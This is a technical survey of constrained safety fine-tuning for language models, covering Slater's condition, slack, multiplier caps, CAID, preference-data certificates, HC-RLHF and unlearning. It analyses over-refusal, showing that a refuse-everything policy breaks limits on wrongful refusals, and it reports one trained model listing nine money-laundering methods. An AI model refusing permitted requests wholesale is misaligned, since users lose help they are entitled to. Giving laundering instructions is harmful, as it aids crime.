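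The same cost model guided the training and measured the result, so the experiment tests whether training achieves the predicted score but gives little evidence of whether people would find the responses safer. As a separate check, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained models' responses with the reference model's. At any given level of helpfulness, their models were the safest of those compared, which included the Safe RLHF model.

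### The extra slack a real network needs

The closed formula describes the best of all possible policies, but training can only produce policies that the network can represent. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) study how this restriction affects strong duality. Their method is called constrained alignment via iterative dualization (CAID).

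Two constants describe the problem. M is an upper bound on the size of every reward and of every value of h. The constant ν measures how badly the network can fail to represent a policy. For every possible policy, some setting of the weights must come within ν of it on every prompt, both in total difference of response probabilities and in KL divergence from the reference model. The theorem then requires slack from the network itself. Some setting of the weights must exceed every required improvement by at least

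Mν + ξ, for some ξ > 0.

The term Mν appears because the proof raises the safety limit by Mν and takes the best of all policies that meet this stricter limit. Some network policy is within ν of that policy, so their safety values differ by at most Mν, and the network policy therefore meets the original limit. The stricter problem must also satisfy Slater's condition, so the slack must exceed Mν.

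Given this slack, the constrained problem for the network and its priced version have optimal values that differ by at most

(M + β + Mλ_ν) ν,

where λ_ν is the optimal multiplier under the stricter limit (with several limits, the sum of the multipliers). Only the slack that remains after tightening can keep λ_ν small, and the usual argument bounds it by the range of the objective divided by ξ. So ξ now plays the role that ζ played before. A network whose slack barely exceeds Mν satisfies the theorem but gets a very weak bound.

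Zhang and colleagues give no value for ν, so the numbers here are only illustrative. The safety scores in their plots run from about −50 to 30, so M = 50 is reasonable. If ν is 0.05, the network misplaces at most 2.5 per cent of the probability on any prompt, and Mν is 2.5 points. The experiments required improvements of 3 to 9 points, so some network would have to improve by more than 5.5 points at the lowest requirement and by more than 11.5 at the highest. With λ_ν = 1, the two optimal values could still differ by 5 points.

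Taken literally, the assumption about ν is also too strong to hold. A policy can give an arbitrary response to each prompt, and there are vastly more such policies than settings of a network's weights. For some of these policies, every setting therefore gives almost no probability to the specified response on at least one prompt. This puts ν close to 2, the largest possible difference in probabilities, and the required slack close to 2M, but no policy can have slack above M.

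Zhang and colleagues call a small ν reasonable because large networks can approximate any function and because fine-tuned models stay close to the reference model. The first reason doesn't show that ν is small for a network of fixed size, because it relies on enlarging the network until it is accurate enough. The second is more convincing, because the proof of the duality theorem uses ν for only one policy, the best one under the stricter limit, which is a reweighted version of the reference model. A value of ν for that policy alone would be enough, and it could be small. Measuring it would still be hard, because that policy's probabilities are known only up to an unknown scaling factor for each prompt, and the network that comes closest to it is unknown.

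Further theorems bound how far the trained model's safety can be from that of the best allowed policy. They also assume that some policy is strictly safer than the models the method produces. For one-shot training the bound is

√( 2L (M + β + Mλ*) ν ),

where L is the largest curvature of d. If the safety scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, L is about 100/0.1 = 1,000. With the same illustrative values and λ* = 1, the bound is 100 points. To guarantee an error below 1 point, ν would have to be about 0.000005. The theorem shows that the error vanishes as networks become more expressive, but it doesn't explain why real models come within a point or two of their targets.

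### Correcting the multiplier between training rounds

One-shot training never checks whether the finished model meets the requirement. CAID adds this check. It starts from the one-shot value of λ and repeats two steps:

1. Generate responses with the current model, measure the average improvement in safety, and raise λ if it is below the requirement or lower it if it is above.
2. Train the model on reward plus the new λ times safety.

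In the methods described earlier, a thin margin can make the cap on λ too low. Here λ has no cap, but a thin margin can still require a larger λ than a few rounds of updates reach.

Zhang and colleagues compared CAID with one-shot training, using the same reference model, scoring models and data as Huang and colleagues. CAID ran for four rounds, each with one pass over the training data, and used 64 responses to each of 600 prompts to update λ. One-shot training made four passes with a fixed λ. The repeated measurements added about two and a half hours per model, bringing the total to about six hours on several processors.

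| Required improvement in safety | Safety, one-shot | Safety, CAID | Helpfulness, one-shot | Helpfulness, CAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 |

All figures are improvements over the reference model. One-shot training fell short at every requirement from 3 to 7 and overshot at 8 and 9. It missed by an average of 1.5 points in either direction, compared with 0.7 for CAID. CAID's point estimate fell short only at a requirement of 4, where the 95 per cent interval (2.7 to 4.2) includes the target. The CAID results for 3 and 4 are identical, which may be a copying error in the paper. At 9, CAID overshot by 2.4 points, more than one-shot training did.

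The one-shot results are much worse than those Huang and colleagues reported for similar requirements. The runs differed in batch size and in the number of passes over the data (three in the earlier paper, four here), among other things, so the accuracy of one-shot training seems to depend on such details. The calculation predicts the behaviour of an ideal model, so the developer cannot use it to detect when a particular training run misses the requirement.

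A poor choice of λ probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The wrong λ should move a model along the trade-off, making it safer but less helpful, or the reverse. But CAID's models were more helpful at every requirement and safer at all but one. They may have learned more from the repeated training, or they may have drifted further from the reference model, which neither score penalizes.

The theory doesn't predict CAID's advantage either. For equal multipliers, the bound on CAID's error in safety is at least twice the bound for one-shot training. Both bounds apply to models fully optimised for their multiplier, whereas in practice CAID can correct for incomplete optimisation.

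### How much slack the tests had

The slack in these experiments depends on the highest safety score that any policy could reach. A natural estimate is the score of a model trained for safety alone. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model but show its score only as a point on a plot whose safety axis ends at about 12.5 points. By that estimate, the slack is at most about 9.5 points when the required score is 3 and at most about 3.5 when it is 9.

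CAID reports a model that improves by 11.4 points, so at least that much improvement is reachable as measured by the cost model. The margin is therefore at least about 8.4 points at a requirement of 3 and 2.4 at a requirement of 9. With the earlier illustrative values, the theorem would need a margin of more than 2.5 points. The margin is clearly large enough at the lower requirements, but at the strictest one the bound is too close to 2.5 to tell.

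The true ceiling is probably higher than the safety-only model suggests. That model was trained on human labels but scored by the cost model, and DPO penalizes drift from the reference model. The definition of slack has no such penalty, so a policy far from the reference model also counts. The safety-only model still described ways to launder money when a tester asked, and a policy that refused such requests might score higher. Slack on the cost model's scale is not the same as slack in real safety, which would need separate evidence.

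The same example shows that a model can become safer on average and still give a harmful answer. The one-shot model for a requirement of 7 had improved by 6.5 points, but it answered the question about money laundering with a detailed list of nine methods. CAID's model for the same requirement declined to help.

### Two limits at once

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to maximise helpfulness while requiring minimum improvements in harmlessness and humour. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on a dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, and tried 14 combinations of required improvements. Most of the trained models met both requirements or came close, but in three cases the 95 per cent interval for at least one score lay entirely below its target.

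The model trained with requirements of 0.3 for harmlessness and 1.2 for humour missed most clearly, scoring only 0.18 and 0.94. Those requirements were achievable, at least according to the measured scores, because another model, trained with a requirement of 1.0 on each, scored 1.08 and 1.21.

The second model exceeds the harmlessness threshold of 0.3 by 0.78 but the humour threshold of 1.2 by only about 0.01, so its slack is about 0.01. This is less than the measurement error, since the 95 per cent interval for its humour score runs from 1.15 to 1.27. Other policies may have more slack, but none was found among the 14 trained models.

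A developer who saw only the first model might conclude that the targets were unachievable. More rounds of training might have helped, since these runs had only three. Comparing models trained for different requirements requires nothing extra and can show that a missed target is achievable.

### Later methods with the same assumption

The closed form for d(λ) requires no training, so it also suits methods that don't change the language model's weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* assumes Slater's condition and estimates λ from a small set of prompts by binary search, which works because the expected cost never rises as λ grows. One version then generates several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest combined score.

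The search covers only the interval from 0 to a maximum Λ because, according to the paper, the best value, λ*, might otherwise not be finite. Under Slater's condition λ* is always finite, because a policy with positive slack makes d(λ) grow without limit as λ increases. The maximum matters when the margin is zero, or so small that λ* exceeds Λ. In the second case the search returns Λ, and the system doesn't meet the safety constraint.

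*ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) adopts the slack requirement of Zhang and colleagues for a different task, turning questions into database queries. The reward is 1 if a query returns the correct result and 0 otherwise. At least 95 per cent of responses must satisfy each of five constraints, on things such as correct format, response length and whether the query runs. The multipliers change during training, as in Safe RLHF. Using a model with three billion weights, the method answered 82.0 per cent of questions correctly on one standard test, compared with 79.3 per cent for the leading reinforcement learning method when Chen and colleagues reran it.

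No policy can satisfy a constraint more than 100 per cent of the time, so the slack is at most 0.05. Rewards go up to 1, so M (B in the paper) is at least 1, and the theorem needs slack of at least ν + ξ. The earlier illustration's ν = 0.05 would use up all the available slack. The training curves show all five measures improving and levelling off, so the method can work well in practice. However, the theorem covers it only if ν is below 0.05.

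## Certifying slack from preference data

In the fine-tuning experiments, slack could be seen only after training, when some trained model beat its target. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, show how a developer can test for it before training. Their theorems assume Slater's condition, but a developer can also use the preference data behind the scores to certify the condition and a lower bound on the margin ζ.

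### Scores from two groups of judges

The developer has N comparisons and cannot collect more. In each one, the reference model answers a prompt twice, and two groups of judges each pick the response they prefer. The first group represents the main users, and the second represents a group whose interests the system has to protect. The same mathematics applies to separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Training should maximise the first group's average score, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, while keeping the second group's average score S(π) at or above b. The paper's symbols are J_min for b and ρ for slack.

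Nobody observes the scores directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of paired comparisons, judges prefer one response to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the first response's score minus the second's. Latham and Moharrami also assume that each group's score is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. The feature vector has length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most B, so every score lies between −B and B. The developer estimates the weights as those that make the observed choices most likely.

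### The certificate

1. For every prompt, pick the response with the highest estimated second score. This gives the greedy policy.
2. Average its estimated second scores over all prompts.
3. Subtract the limit b.
4. Subtract e, an upper bound on the error in the average.

If the remainder is positive, with high probability the greedy policy has at least that much slack, and ζ is at least as large. Picking the highest estimates favours responses whose estimates happen to be too high, but this doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the error bound holds for all policies at once, including those chosen after looking at the data.

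The error bound is

e = q √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ),

where ψ is the policy's average feature vector and the matrix V records how much the compared responses differed in each direction of feature space. The radius q describes the uncertainty in the weights and shrinks as 1/√N. The square root is large when the policy depends on features that rarely differed between the two responses in a pair, so a large dataset with poor coverage can still give a weak certificate.

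Suppose B = 1 and there are two equally common kinds of prompt, whose best responses have estimated second scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The average is 0.7. With a limit of 0.4 and an error bound of 0.2, the certified slack is 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.1. With a quarter of the data, the error bound doubles to 0.4 and the same calculation gives −0.1. The last column of the table assumes that the same error bound applies to every policy.

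| Estimated average | Limit | Error bound | Remainder | Possible values of ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 to 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 to −0.1 |

In the second row the certificate fails, but the true margin may be just as large as in the first. Only the third row shows that slack is absent, because no policy reaches the limit even if every policy's estimate is 0.2 too low.

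The certificate is guaranteed to succeed when ζ exceeds 2e. The estimate for the truly safest policy is at most e too low, the greedy policy's estimate is at least as high, and step 4 subtracts another e. The error therefore has to shrink in proportion to ζ, and the number of comparisons grows as 1/ζ², as it does with a simulator. The certified value also errs on the low side, which is harmless when it is used to set a multiplier cap.

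Latham and Moharrami derive such a cap. Its numerator is the estimated objective of the best policy without a limit, minus that of the greedy policy, plus twice the error in the first group's scores. Its denominator is the certified slack. If the two objectives are 0.8 and 0.1, the error is 0.2 and the slack is 0.1, the cap is (0.7 + 0.4)/0.1 = 11. For real text it could be much higher, because the greedy policy always gives the same response to a prompt and so incurs a large drift penalty. If the reference model gives each of a response's 100 tokens a probability of one half, always choosing that response produces about 69 units of divergence. At a penalty weight of 0.1, that adds almost 7 to the numerator and, with the same slack, almost 70 to the cap. A policy that spreads its probability over several good responses would give a lower cap, as long as it still has slack.

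### What the certificate assumes about scores and prompts

The certificate applies to an average over a known distribution of prompts, so it gives no assurance if users ask different kinds of questions after release.

The linear score model also has to be correct, meaning that the judges' true scores are a weighted sum of the text encoder's features. Fitting a linear layer on top of a fixed encoder doesn't show this, because the fit produces weights either way. If the model is wrong, more data may not remove the error. Developers also usually train reward models in a way that changes the features, and the confidence bound doesn't automatically cover that case.

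A model can rank every case correctly and still get the average wrong. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that safety costs often have a heavy tail, because one accident leads to others, while Bradley–Terry models tend to learn a symmetric distribution. Suppose the average cost is capped at 0, and nine runs in ten have a cost of −1 while the tenth has a cost of 12. The true average is 0.3, so the policy violates the cap. A model that assigns the bad run a cost of 2 ranks all the runs correctly but gives an average of −0.7. A certificate based on this model would wrongly show slack of 0.7.

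As a remedy, Li and colleagues train the model to push the cost of unsafe runs above a positive value instead of just above zero. This makes the learned tail heavier, which errs on the side of caution. But the designer chooses that value, and the comparisons don't show how bad the worst runs are.

### Comparisons do not fix the zero point

As in one-shot alignment, comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the scores. If judges prefer the milder of two responses 73 per cent of the time, the scores differ by 1, but all three pairs of scores in the table fit the judges' choices equally well.

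| Milder response | Harsher response | Margin for a limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

An absolute limit and the slack above it are therefore meaningless until something other than preference data fixes the zero point. Latham and Moharrami explicitly require the limit to use the same calibrated scale as the true scores. Their linear model has a definite zero because their assumptions rule out adding a constant to every score. But that zero comes from the encoder. It is the score of a response whose features are all zero, and no judge ever said that such a response was acceptable.

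A limit relative to the reference model, like the one Huang and colleagues set, avoids the problem and can also make the certificate easier to obtain. Latham and Moharrami take their confidence bound from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), which gives an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never differs, so the comparisons contain no information about its weight. The error in either score can therefore be arbitrarily large, but the error in the difference between them remains small. With a relative limit, step 4 needs only the error in the difference between the greedy policy and the reference model.

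But a relative limit is a different requirement from an absolute one. A model that improves on a very harmful reference model by one point may still be very harmful, and a reference model that is already safe may have little room to improve. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) guarantees only that the new policy is unlikely to be worse than an initial policy that the user chooses. The initial policy meets that requirement with zero slack, so ζ here is the largest improvement over it that any policy can achieve.

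The other solution is to collect absolute judgements. Li and colleagues show that a label of "safe" or "unsafe" works like a comparison with an imaginary case exactly on the limit, so it fixes the zero point of the scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response with an average score and a spread. In that model, comparisons fix neither the zero point nor the scale, but judgements against two different thresholds are enough to fix both.

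When a model trains on both labels and comparisons, the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) note in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that k responses provide k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so five responses provide 5 labels and 10 comparisons. In their five-response example, a response labelled safe scores on the unsafe side of zero because it is slightly worse than other safe ones. They also found that the cost model from Safe RLHF gave harmless advice to call a locksmith an unsafe score of 0.80. They call the flaw structural, which seems too strong. A model can satisfy both labels and comparisons when the two agree and scores can grow without limit, and a developer can also give the labels more weight. Their own cost model uses labels alone and agrees with human safety judgements about 92 per cent of the time.

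### Why a wide range of scores is expensive

The radius q contains the factor

2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B),

which is 9.5 when B is 1 and 405 when B is 3, about 43 times as large. Two scores can differ by as much as 2B. At a difference of 2, judges agree on the better response 88 per cent of the time, and at a difference of 6 they agree 99.8 per cent of the time. Once nearly everyone agrees, further comparisons say little about whether the difference is 6 or 8, so the estimate of its size stays poor.

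An appendix to Latham and Moharrami's paper states the radius with explicit constants. The table gives this radius for a model with ten features, a failure allowance of 5 per cent, and comparisons that cover all ten directions as evenly as the setting permits.

| B | Factor | Comparisons that guarantee an error of at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 490,000 |
| 2 | 57 | 17 million |
| 3 | 405 | 890 million |

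The successful certificate in the earlier example would therefore need about half a million comparisons, for a model with only ten features. A larger error may be acceptable with a wider range, but even an error of 0.6 at B = 3 requires almost 100 million comparisons. The appendix has a second formula that grows more slowly with B, but with its constants included, it improves on the first only when B is above roughly 3.3.

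Latham and Moharrami's experiment is far outside this range. They used about 74,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF data and 768 features, with safety as the objective and helpfulness as the constraint. The longest fitted weight vector had a length of about 116, which gives the factor 101 digits. The average scores they report all lie between −2 and 0, which suggests that real differences are much smaller than the 232 the bound allows. This bound is not useful, but one based on the differences that actually occur might be.

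The experiment also had slack by construction, because it set the limit 70 per cent of the way from the reference policy's estimated helpfulness to the greedy policy's. This leaves an estimated slack of about 0.10. The trained policy met the limit on test data, according to the same fitted scores. This shows that the multiplier search works, but it does not test the certificate, because the limit and the result both come from estimated scores.

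### Training that stops when slack is uncertain

Latham and Moharrami's basic algorithm can fall short of the limit by the full error in the second score. Their conservative variant avoids this by tightening the limit from b to b + ε, where ε bounds the error in the second score of every response.

1. Check whether the best policy without any limit already reaches b + ε according to the estimates. If it does, return it.
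2. Otherwise compute the greedy policy's estimated slack above b + ε. If this is not positive, stop and report that the tightened problem has no certified slack.
3. Use that slack to calculate a multiplier R that is large enough to enforce the tightened limit.
4. Search between 0 and R by repeated halving. Always keep the upper end at a multiplier whose policy reaches b + ε, and return the policy at the upper end.

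The returned policy then satisfies the real limit with high probability. A true margin above 2ε is enough for step 2 to succeed, but if step 2 fails, the original limit may still be achievable.

The loss in the objective is at most 2λε, where λ is the returned multiplier, plus a term for errors in the first group's scores and a term that halves with every search step. In the earlier example, with ε = 0.2, the tightened limit is 0.6 and the greedy policy satisfies it with a margin of 0.1, so R is 0.7/0.1 = 7. Before the search, the bound on the loss therefore includes 2Rε = 2.8, which is more than the whole range of scores. If the search returns a multiplier of 0.5, this term falls to 0.2. A small margin makes the guarantee useless before the search, but the developer can still get a useful one afterwards.

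The search relies on exact averages because a wrong sign at one step could send it to the wrong half. Computing exact averages is practical when each prompt has a short list of candidate responses, but not when a language model can write anything. A network trained to imitate the returned policy would also add errors, as in one-shot alignment.

### Testing the finished model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, leave open whether the problem has slack and test the trained model instead. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. The constraint caps the average cost, as in Safe RLHF, and training tightens it by a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs. The finished model then answers the held-out prompts, and a cost model scores the answers. From these scores the method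 computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

average + t × (standard deviation)/√m,

where m is the number of held-out prompts and t comes from Student's t-test. If the bound is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the model. If not, it returns "No Solution Found". (The printed algorithm always compares the bound with zero, which is correct only if the limit is zero.)

With 4,000 held-out prompts, a standard deviation of 10 points and a 10 per cent failure allowance, a model must beat the limit by a measured 0.2 points to pass the test. A model whose true slack is 0.2 points passes half the time, and one with a slack of 0.4 passes 90 per cent of the time. The limit is tightened much more during training, because Chittepu and colleagues inflate the tightening to allow for repeated checks on the same data. With batches of 128 responses, their formula tightens the limit by about 5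 points. A problem with a margin of 1 point could therefore have models that would pass the test but none that satisfy the training constraint.

The t-test assumes that the average of the scores follows a normal distribution. This is a good approximation for large samples unless harm is so rare and severe that the sample may contain none of the worst responses. An alternative in the appendix, based on Hoeffding's inequality, needs only a known range of scores. For a range of 80 points, it raises the required measured slack from 0.2 to about 1.4.

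In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion weights, every candidate passed the test, and none was unsafe on a larger set of prompts. This is consistent with the promised failure rate of at most 10 per cent, but no trial produced a candidate that the test should have rejected. In a second experiment, with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all of them, down to an average cost of −12. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Since a model can reach −12, a limit of zero leaves a margin of about 12 points on this cost model. The 30 trials used a limit of zero, so they were probably easy cases.

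However, zero on this scale has no clear meaning, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons and dropped the terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate harmful from harmless responses. It is therefore unknown how much real harm the guaranteed limit allows. In an independent evaluation on 100 prompts, GPT-4o mini rated HC-RLHF's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 per cent of cases and more harmful in 29 per cent. This is evidence that HC-RLHF improves on Safe RLHF, but it does not show how harmful its responses are in absolute terms.

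HC-RLHF's test and Latham and Moharrami's certificate also cover different errors. The test accounts for sampling error in the prompts and responses but assumes the cost model is correct, while the certificate accounts for errors in the fitted scores but assumes the prompt distribution is known. A developer who is unsure of both the cost model and the prompt distribution would have to subtract both errors from the slack, and so would need more slack for any to remain.

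HC-RLHF needs no Slater condition for its guarantee, because returning "No Solution Found" counts as safe. If no policy has slack, the developer will probably get no model. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the developer may then go back to the base model, but the guarantee does not cover that model, which may be less safe than the rejected one. The developer can run the same test on the base model if the two tests split the allowed failure probability.

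## Whether refusal provides a comfortably safe policy

Certifying slack from data takes substantial resources, and it may seem unnecessary for a limit on harm, because a language model can decline every request. A model that does so gives no harmful answers. If the limit allows harmful answers to 1 per cent of harmful requests, this model stays below it by the full percentage point. No policy can do better, so the developer knows without testing that the Slater margin ζ is exactly 0.01.

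The option to refuse every request is the best argument that safety limits leave slack, and it works for any limit above zero as long as only answers can do harm. With rewards between 0 and 1 and slack of 0.01, it also gives a multiplier cap of 1/0.01 = 100, which is certain to be high enough.

### The void action

The idea comes from the study of budgets. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) considers a learner whose choices use up limited resources. For example, a retailer with 100 items offers a price to each of 1,000 customers in turn, and every sale uses up one item. The process stops when any resource runs out.

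The learner can choose a null arm, which later papers call the void action. It earns nothing and uses no resource except time. Badanidiyuru and colleagues can assume this arm exists without narrowing their results, because a learner that would skip rounds can instead make its other choices first and fill the remaining rounds arbitrarily.

The retailer's stock allows 0.1 sales per customer on average. The void action uses none of it, so its slack is the full budget of 0.1. As Bernasconi and colleagues note, algorithms for budgets usually rely on this slack to cap their multipliers. A model that refuses a request takes the void action, with harm as the resource.

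A void action also lets a system make up for past violations. In *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (2022), the learner has a recovery phase in which it makes only safe decisions, and it needs only a lower bound on the margin. Suppose a model has given 200 harmful answers to 10,000 harmful requests, twice what a 1 per cent limit allows. If it refuses the next 10,000, its average harm rate falls to 1 per cent. If it instead keeps answering with a harm rate of 0.8 per cent, it needs 50,000 further requests to reach the same average.

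### Written rules that favour inaction

Some of the rules AI companies write for their models have the same structure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, puts certain rules at a "root" level that neither users nor developers can override. Most are prohibitions, such as those on contributing to catastrophic risks or causing direct physical harm. If two root principles conflict, the model should "default to inaction". This is a sensible fallback because a model that does nothing complies with nearly all prohibitions.

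Inaction settles conflicts between root rules, but it doesn't satisfy the whole document, because at least one root rule requires action. The assistant must try to follow all applicable instructions from the system, developers and users, so a model that refuses everything breaks this rule with every ordinary request. For its own consumer products, OpenAI also promises people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

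### A second limit removes the easy answer

*Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically where the argument stops holding. It allows "at most" limits on a total, such as a budget, and "at least" limits. With a void action and only "at most" limits, Slater's condition holds automatically. But a retailer who must sell at least 50 items cannot do so by offering nothing, so with "at least" limits the condition has to be assumed. The paper describes this assumption as mild.

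For a language model, the second limit is usually on wrongful refusals, meaning refusals of benign requests. Suppose a developer allows harmful answers to at most 1 per cent of harmful requests and refusals of at most 5 per cent of benign ones. The refusal limit is worded like a budget, but inaction can't satisfy it because refusals count against it. The void action is to refuse every request, including all the benign ones, which is twenty times the allowance.

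Suppose the best model the developer can train has a harm rate of 0.8 per cent and a wrongful refusal rate of 4.5 per cent.

| Policy | Harmful answers (limit 1%) | Wrongful refusals (limit 5%) | Smaller slack, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% | −95 |
| Answer everything | 100% | 0% | −99 |
| Best trained model | 0.8% | 4.5% | 0.2 |
| Same model, plus 0.3% random refusals | about 0.8% | about 4.8% | just over 0.2 |

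The trained model clears the two limits by 0.2 and 0.5 points, and with several limits the smallest slack counts. Random refusals can shift a little slack from the looser limit to the tighter one, but the best mixture of the model and refusal raises the smallest slack only to 0.2025 points. Refusing at random is a poor way to reduce harm here because it blocks so many benign requests for each harmful answer it prevents.

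ζ has fallen from 0.01 with the limit on harm alone to about 0.002. This raises the multiplier cap from 100 to about 500 and the number of samples in the bound for zero violation 25-fold. The developer also no longer knows ζ in advance, because it now depends on how well a model can tell harmful requests from benign ones. Slivkins and colleagues' main algorithm needs ζ as an input, but does not need a policy that attains it. Even checking this one model's harm rate takes a lot of data. If the measured rate is 0.8 per cent, the developer needs about 5,400 harmful prompts before a one-sided 95 per cent confidence bound falls below 1 per cent.

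The margin also depends on the units. Slivkins and colleagues measure slack as a fraction of each limit. By that measure the model has 20 per cent slack on harm and 10 per cent on refusals, so the refusal limit is now the tighter one. If the developer rewords it as "answer at least 95 per cent of benign requests", the slack is 0.5 out of 95, or about 0.5 per cent. Nothing about the model has changed, but the algorithm's error bound is 19 times larger. (Measuring slack relative to the limit doesn't make a strict harm limit any cheaper. Refusal then has a slack of 100 per cent, but the bound gains a factor of one over the limit, which is again 100.)

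### Requests that nobody can tell apart

A better model can often reduce both error rates, but some requests are worded the same whether or not the sender means harm. For example, a student or a poisoner might ask how a toxin acts. This overlap limits ζ no matter how capable the model is.

Suppose such requests make up 2 per cent of harmful requests and 6 per cent of benign ones, and a perfect model handles all others correctly. If it answers a share x of the ambiguous requests, its harm rate is 2x per cent and its wrongful refusal rate is 6(1 − x) per cent. The slacks on the two limits are

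1 − 2x and 5 − 6(1 − x) = 6x − 1.

The two margins are equal at x = 0.25, where each is half a point. No policy based only on a request's wording can make both larger. If ambiguous requests make up 10 per cent of benign requests instead of 6, the best choice is x = 0.5, and both margins are zero. With any larger share, no policy meets both limits.

More training cannot create slack in that case. The developer would have to relax a limit or give the model more information, for instance by verifying that a user works at a research laboratory.

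### When doing nothing does harm

The argument from refusal also assumes that refusing is harmless. In bandits with knapsacks this is true by definition, because the void action uses no stock. But a person who asks whether two medicines are dangerous together may take them anyway if the model declines to answer. If the developer counts any resulting injury as harm, refusal has its own harm rate, and its slack is the limit minus that rate. With a limit of 1 per cent, a harm rate of 0.6 per cent leaves a slack of 0.4 percentage points. If the rate is 2 per cent, refusing everything violates the limit.

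How often a refusal causes harm depends on the service. In a chatbot that mostly edits documents, a refusal rarely does more than waste time. For a medical helpline, the safest policy probably answers many questions, so its slack has to come from the accuracy of its answers.

Agents carry out tasks in many steps, so the harm of stopping depends on when they stop. An agent moving a company's records to a new system might delete the old copy before checking the new one. Declining the task at the start leaves the records unchanged, while stopping after the deletion may lose them. A policy that declines every task at the start never reaches this dangerous state, so it still has slack if the limit applies to whole runs. But the developer can no longer rely on stopping the agent whenever something looks wrong. Stopping safely after the deletion requires a plan, such as restoring the old copy first.

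An agent that takes over unfinished work doesn't even have a safe starting point. If the previous worker has already deleted the old copy, every available action carries some risk, and whether any policy meets the limit depends on how large those risks are.

### Penalties and bounds on drift

Refusing everything also takes a model far from its reference model. Whether this removes the slack depends on how the developer controls drift. In the fine-tuning methods described earlier, drift only lowers the objective, so a policy far from the reference model still counts as strictly feasible. A hard bound on the KL divergence may rule out the same policy.

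Suppose 90 per cent of prompts are benign and 10 per cent are harmful, and the reference model refuses a benign prompt 0.1 per cent of the time and a harmful one half the time. If a model always refuses a given prompt, and words its refusals as the reference model would, its divergence from the reference model on that prompt is ln(1/q), where q is the reference model's probability of refusing. That is 6.9 for a benign prompt and 0.69 for a harmful one.

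| Policy | Average divergence | Allowed with a penalty | Allowed with a hard bound of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 6.3 | yes | no |
| Refuse only harmful prompts | 0.07 | yes | yes |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, refusing everything worsens the objective by about 0.63. Using that policy to bound the multiplier for a 1 per cent harm limit gives (1 + 0.63)/0.01 = 163 instead of 100. This increase is modest, given that the policy does not need to recognise harmful prompts.

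The hard bound excludes this policy but easily allows selective refusal if the model can recognise harmful prompts and the reference model already refuses many of them. A reference model with no safety training might refuse a harmful prompt only once in a million tries. Within a hard bound of 1, the new model could refuse only about three quarters of harmful prompts, even if it used the entire allowance on them. If all its other answers to those prompts are harmful, no policy within the bound comes close to meeting the 1 per cent limit. The developer would have to start from a safer reference model or allow more drift.

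### Unlearning, where the limit creates the slack

In machine unlearning, a developer removes particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private data or copyrighted text, while keeping the rest. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, minimise a forgetting loss, which is zero when the model considers every next token equally likely on the text it should forget. The constraint is on a separate set of data that the model should retain. If the reference model's prediction loss on that set is L, the new model's loss may be at most

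(1 + α) L, with α > 0.

They state that strict feasibility holds by construction, which is true if L is positive. The reference model has loss L, which is below the limit of (1 + α)L by αL. Since no prediction loss is below zero, the margin ζ lies between αL and (1 + α)L. With L = 0.5 and α = 0.1, for example, ζ lies between 0.05 and 0.55. The guaranteed slack is small when the reference model fits the retained data very closely. With L = 0.01 and the same α, it is only 0.001.

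This argument is stronger than the one from refusal in one respect, because the reference model is an actual network and so the slack exists among policies that training can reach, not just among all conceivable ones. Strong duality is less certain because the proof assumes convexity, which networks of fixed size generally lack. As in the fine-tuning theorems, the result holds only approximately and only for sufficiently expressive networks.

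The slack protects retention. Forgetting is the objective, so the constraint doesn't guarantee that any particular amount of dangerous or private knowledge disappears. If the developer instead limited the forgetting loss, a model that outputs random tokens would satisfy that limit with slack, just as a model that refuses everything satisfies a harm limit. With limits on both forgetting and retention, neither the random-token model nor the reference model would necessarily satisfy both.

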